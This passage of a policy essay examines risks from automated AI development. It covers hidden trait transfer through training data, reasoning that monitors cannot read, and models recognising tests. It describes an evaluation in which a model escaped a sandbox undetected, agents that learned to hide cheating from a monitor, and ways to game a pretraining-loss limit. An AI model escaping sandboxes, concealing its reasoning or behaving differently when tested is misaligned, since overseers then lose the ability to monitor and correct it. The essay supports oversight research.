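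Worse traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, w, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount, a. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights around w. Then

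change in the teacher's outputs ≈ J a

student's first step towards those outputs ≈ η Jᵀ (J a)

overlap between that step and a ≈ η |J a|²

where η is the learning rate. A squared length can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's or sideways, but never away from them. This is true for any inputs, including numbers that have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap can then have either sign. The result covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be in a long training run.

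Under this condition, a base model trained from scratch shouldn't pick up hidden traits from an older model's text in this way, because it normally starts from new random weights. The risk is greater when a lab keeps training one base model on that model's own output, or converts an old model to a new architecture, as Puzzle and PostNAS do, because the old weights carry over. Reusing weights is much cheaper than starting again, so automation could make it more common.

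A lab can reduce the risk by having a model from a different base write the data. That doesn't help with openly biased or false text, which any model can learn from, but filters might catch such text. The researchers introduced the traits in these experiments on purpose, and how often harmful traits arise and spread this way in ordinary development is unknown.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

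Current models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, and monitors can read that text for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organizations, explain why this works in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

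A different architecture could remove this need, for example by running the same layers many times before each token or by passing the model's internal state straight to the next step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas an internal state of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold about 131,000 bits.

An automated search that selects for low loss has no safeguard against designs whose reasoning people can't follow. ASI-ARCH's scoring formula, for example, did not include how easily people could follow a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure how well they can monitor a model and to consider the result when choosing an architecture.

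Models may become harder to monitor even without a new architecture. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, reducing loss is enough to make their written reasoning less informative.

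In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports that this excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

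Unreadable architectures may not become standard. Running a network's layers four times per token takes about four times as much compute, so in any search with a fixed budget, looped designs have to improve results enough to justify the extra compute. Written reasoning is an imperfect safeguard, though it is much easier to check than a list of 8,192 numbers. Vaid describes earlier work in which developers penalized agents when a monitor saw signs of cheating in their reasoning, and the agents learned to cheat without writing down the intention.

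A lab could add a test like AISI's to the score in its architecture search and reject designs that move hard reasoning to where it can't be observed. But small models barely reason, so the problem may not show up in a small-scale trial.

### Models that arrive before their tests

Tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the MMLU exam as an example. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

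Faster progress makes every test go out of date sooner. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. In that time, the company's models would have gained about six points on its capability index at the recent rate of 29 points a year, compared with about three at the earlier rate.

Developers also don't know what to test for. OpenAI can extrapolate its loss curve, but can't tell from it what a better model will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Models also increasingly detect tests. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which makes its good behavior there weaker evidence of good behavior outside tests.

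AISI had anticipated some of these risks. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how it may become harder to check models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

AI can speed up testing by running known tests faster and reading more transcripts than people can. But METR's staff judged that none of the new tests designed by models were useful, while agents are making steady progress on pretraining, where a program scores their work. If that imbalance lasts, automation will help developers build models more than it helps anyone understand them. A frontier base model still takes months to train, which at least gives evaluators some warning.

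### When training gets cheaper

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. The idea is that only a few rich companies can train models above these thresholds, and that dangerous abilities appear above them.

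Better methods undermine this because, as Epoch AI explains, they let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^26 in two and a half years, or in 15 months if automated research doubled the pace.

The compute threshold already misses some capable models. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Many used far less, and some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. The California law still covers a developer that has trained one larger model, but it might not cover a newcomer with an equally capable, more efficient model.

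It is less clear how much small developers will benefit. Many of the largest past gains appeared only at large scale, and labs keep their best methods secret. The leading labs can use new methods too, so a small developer may reach last year's frontier and still be behind. The gap does seem to be narrowing in at least one dangerous area, hacking. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were roughly as capable at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Open-weight models are hard to control after release because anyone can download them. More efficient training may not be the cause of the narrowing, since developers can also train on the outputs of stronger models.

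### OpenAI's suggested limit

The table matches the main proposals with these risks:

| Proposal | Risks it addresses | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on pretraining loss | Progress faster than testing; efficient models that stay below compute thresholds, if their developers take part | False gains; hidden traits; unreadable reasoning, unless the conditions for going further cover it |
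| Limits on R&D compute | Progress faster than testing; rapid gains in efficiency | False gains; hidden traits; unreadable reasoning |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | Gives warning of progress faster than testing | The other four |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Progress faster than testing, slightly; some chance to find flaws before the model helps build its successor | Unreadable reasoning; cheap training elsewhere |
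| Outside assessors inside labs | False gains, unreadable reasoning and weak testing, if they get enough access | Cheap training by developers they don't visit |

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss, together with other measurements, and promise not to train past it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central argument, that loss offers a shared measure "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". Unlike a rule about how many people work on a model, which would soon be out of date, a loss limit would apply equally to a model built entirely by agents.

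Unlike training compute, loss also reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute better. The first limit could matter soon. OpenAI's first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76, and at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in less than five months.

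Labs would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one lab used 30% more tokens than another for the same text, its model would have a loss of 0.58 when the other lab's equally good model had a loss of 0.76, so only the first would fall below a minimum of 0.68. Dividing total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, as bits per byte does, removes this problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

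### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first because its loss was lower, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3.

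Developers could also get around the limit by making their loss look worse. Kaplan argues that they could easily change the training so that the loss rises but the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter "Z". The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives a probability of zero to some tokens that actually occur.

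Subtler versions would be harder to spot. Loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct token, so dividing that probability by 7.4 for one token in a hundred adds 0.02 (0.01 × ln 7.4), enough to raise a model's loss from 0.68 to 0.70. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try a short round of extra training to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, for instance when a company switches to a different training objective. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

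The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

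In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for Anthropic, a limit on loss would cut its pace from about 29 index points a year to about 15, roughly what it was before the acceleration. A limit would probably slow progress by no more than this, because companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

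Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that fine-tuning today's base models is enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They also worry about methods that companies discover but can't use yet. If methods kept improving by 2.5 times a year during a one-year pause, the first model trained afterward would make a 2.5-fold jump in effective compute, and somebody might steal the methods before then. They would still welcome the limit because it buys time and could lead to broader rules, but they would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

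OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, and listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The measure of how well a model evades monitoring comes closest to addressing unreadable reasoning.

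### Limits on research compute

Another approach is to limit the compute that labs spend on experiments. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits on finished models are a poor way to slow AI because labs keep accumulating better methods in the meantime. Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on compute. Larsen and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which companies move chips from capabilities research to other work, but a company could move the chips back and catch up quickly.

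The effect depends on how easily labor can replace compute, the same unsettled question that divides forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI gives a lab ten times as much research labor, and the lab wants its algorithms to improve no faster than today. In Greenblatt's model, it would have to cut its R&D compute by 94%:

10^0.55 × compute^0.45 = 1, so compute = 0.06

If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), a cut of about half would be enough. A cap would therefore work best if compute is already a severe bottleneck, but regulators would have to guess how severe it is.

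Such a cap would also be hard to check, because the same chips can run experiments, train a product or serve customers. It might even make false gains more common, because labs with less compute would have to rely more on small trials and could repeat fewer of them at larger sizes.

### Anthropic's threshold and two-week wait

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has accelerated. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts expected speedups as well as observed ones, which is sensible because it is hard to prove afterward what AI contributed. But the threshold signals acceleration without limiting it, and the company decides when it has been met.

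In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives staff time to look for problems before the model starts writing code and data for its successor. Stein-Perlman ranks delays of this kind second, after caps on compute.

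A two-week wait delays research only slightly because the older model keeps working in the meantime. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, waiting 14 days loses less than three days of progress. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller experiments continued. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Such pauses are therefore useful mostly for what people learn during them. A two-week check could catch a model that cheats openly, but it would probably miss traits that appear only in rare situations and models that recognize tests.

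### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

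Assessors are the most flexible of these remedies because they can look for problems that nobody wrote into a rule. With access to training code and logs, they could find gamed scores, check whether a company had inflated its loss to stay under a limit, or notice that a promising architecture makes a model's reasoning hard to see. A limit on loss would need someone to judge compliance anyway, and Larsen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's suggestion doesn't name anyone to do so.

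Unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can order a bank to change its practices, these assessors can only report what they find. Companies can also still withhold a lot, as Anthropic did when it heavily redacted METR's November report. And assessors at two American companies can't see what happens at an efficient newcomer elsewhere, whose base model may need too little compute to attract attention.
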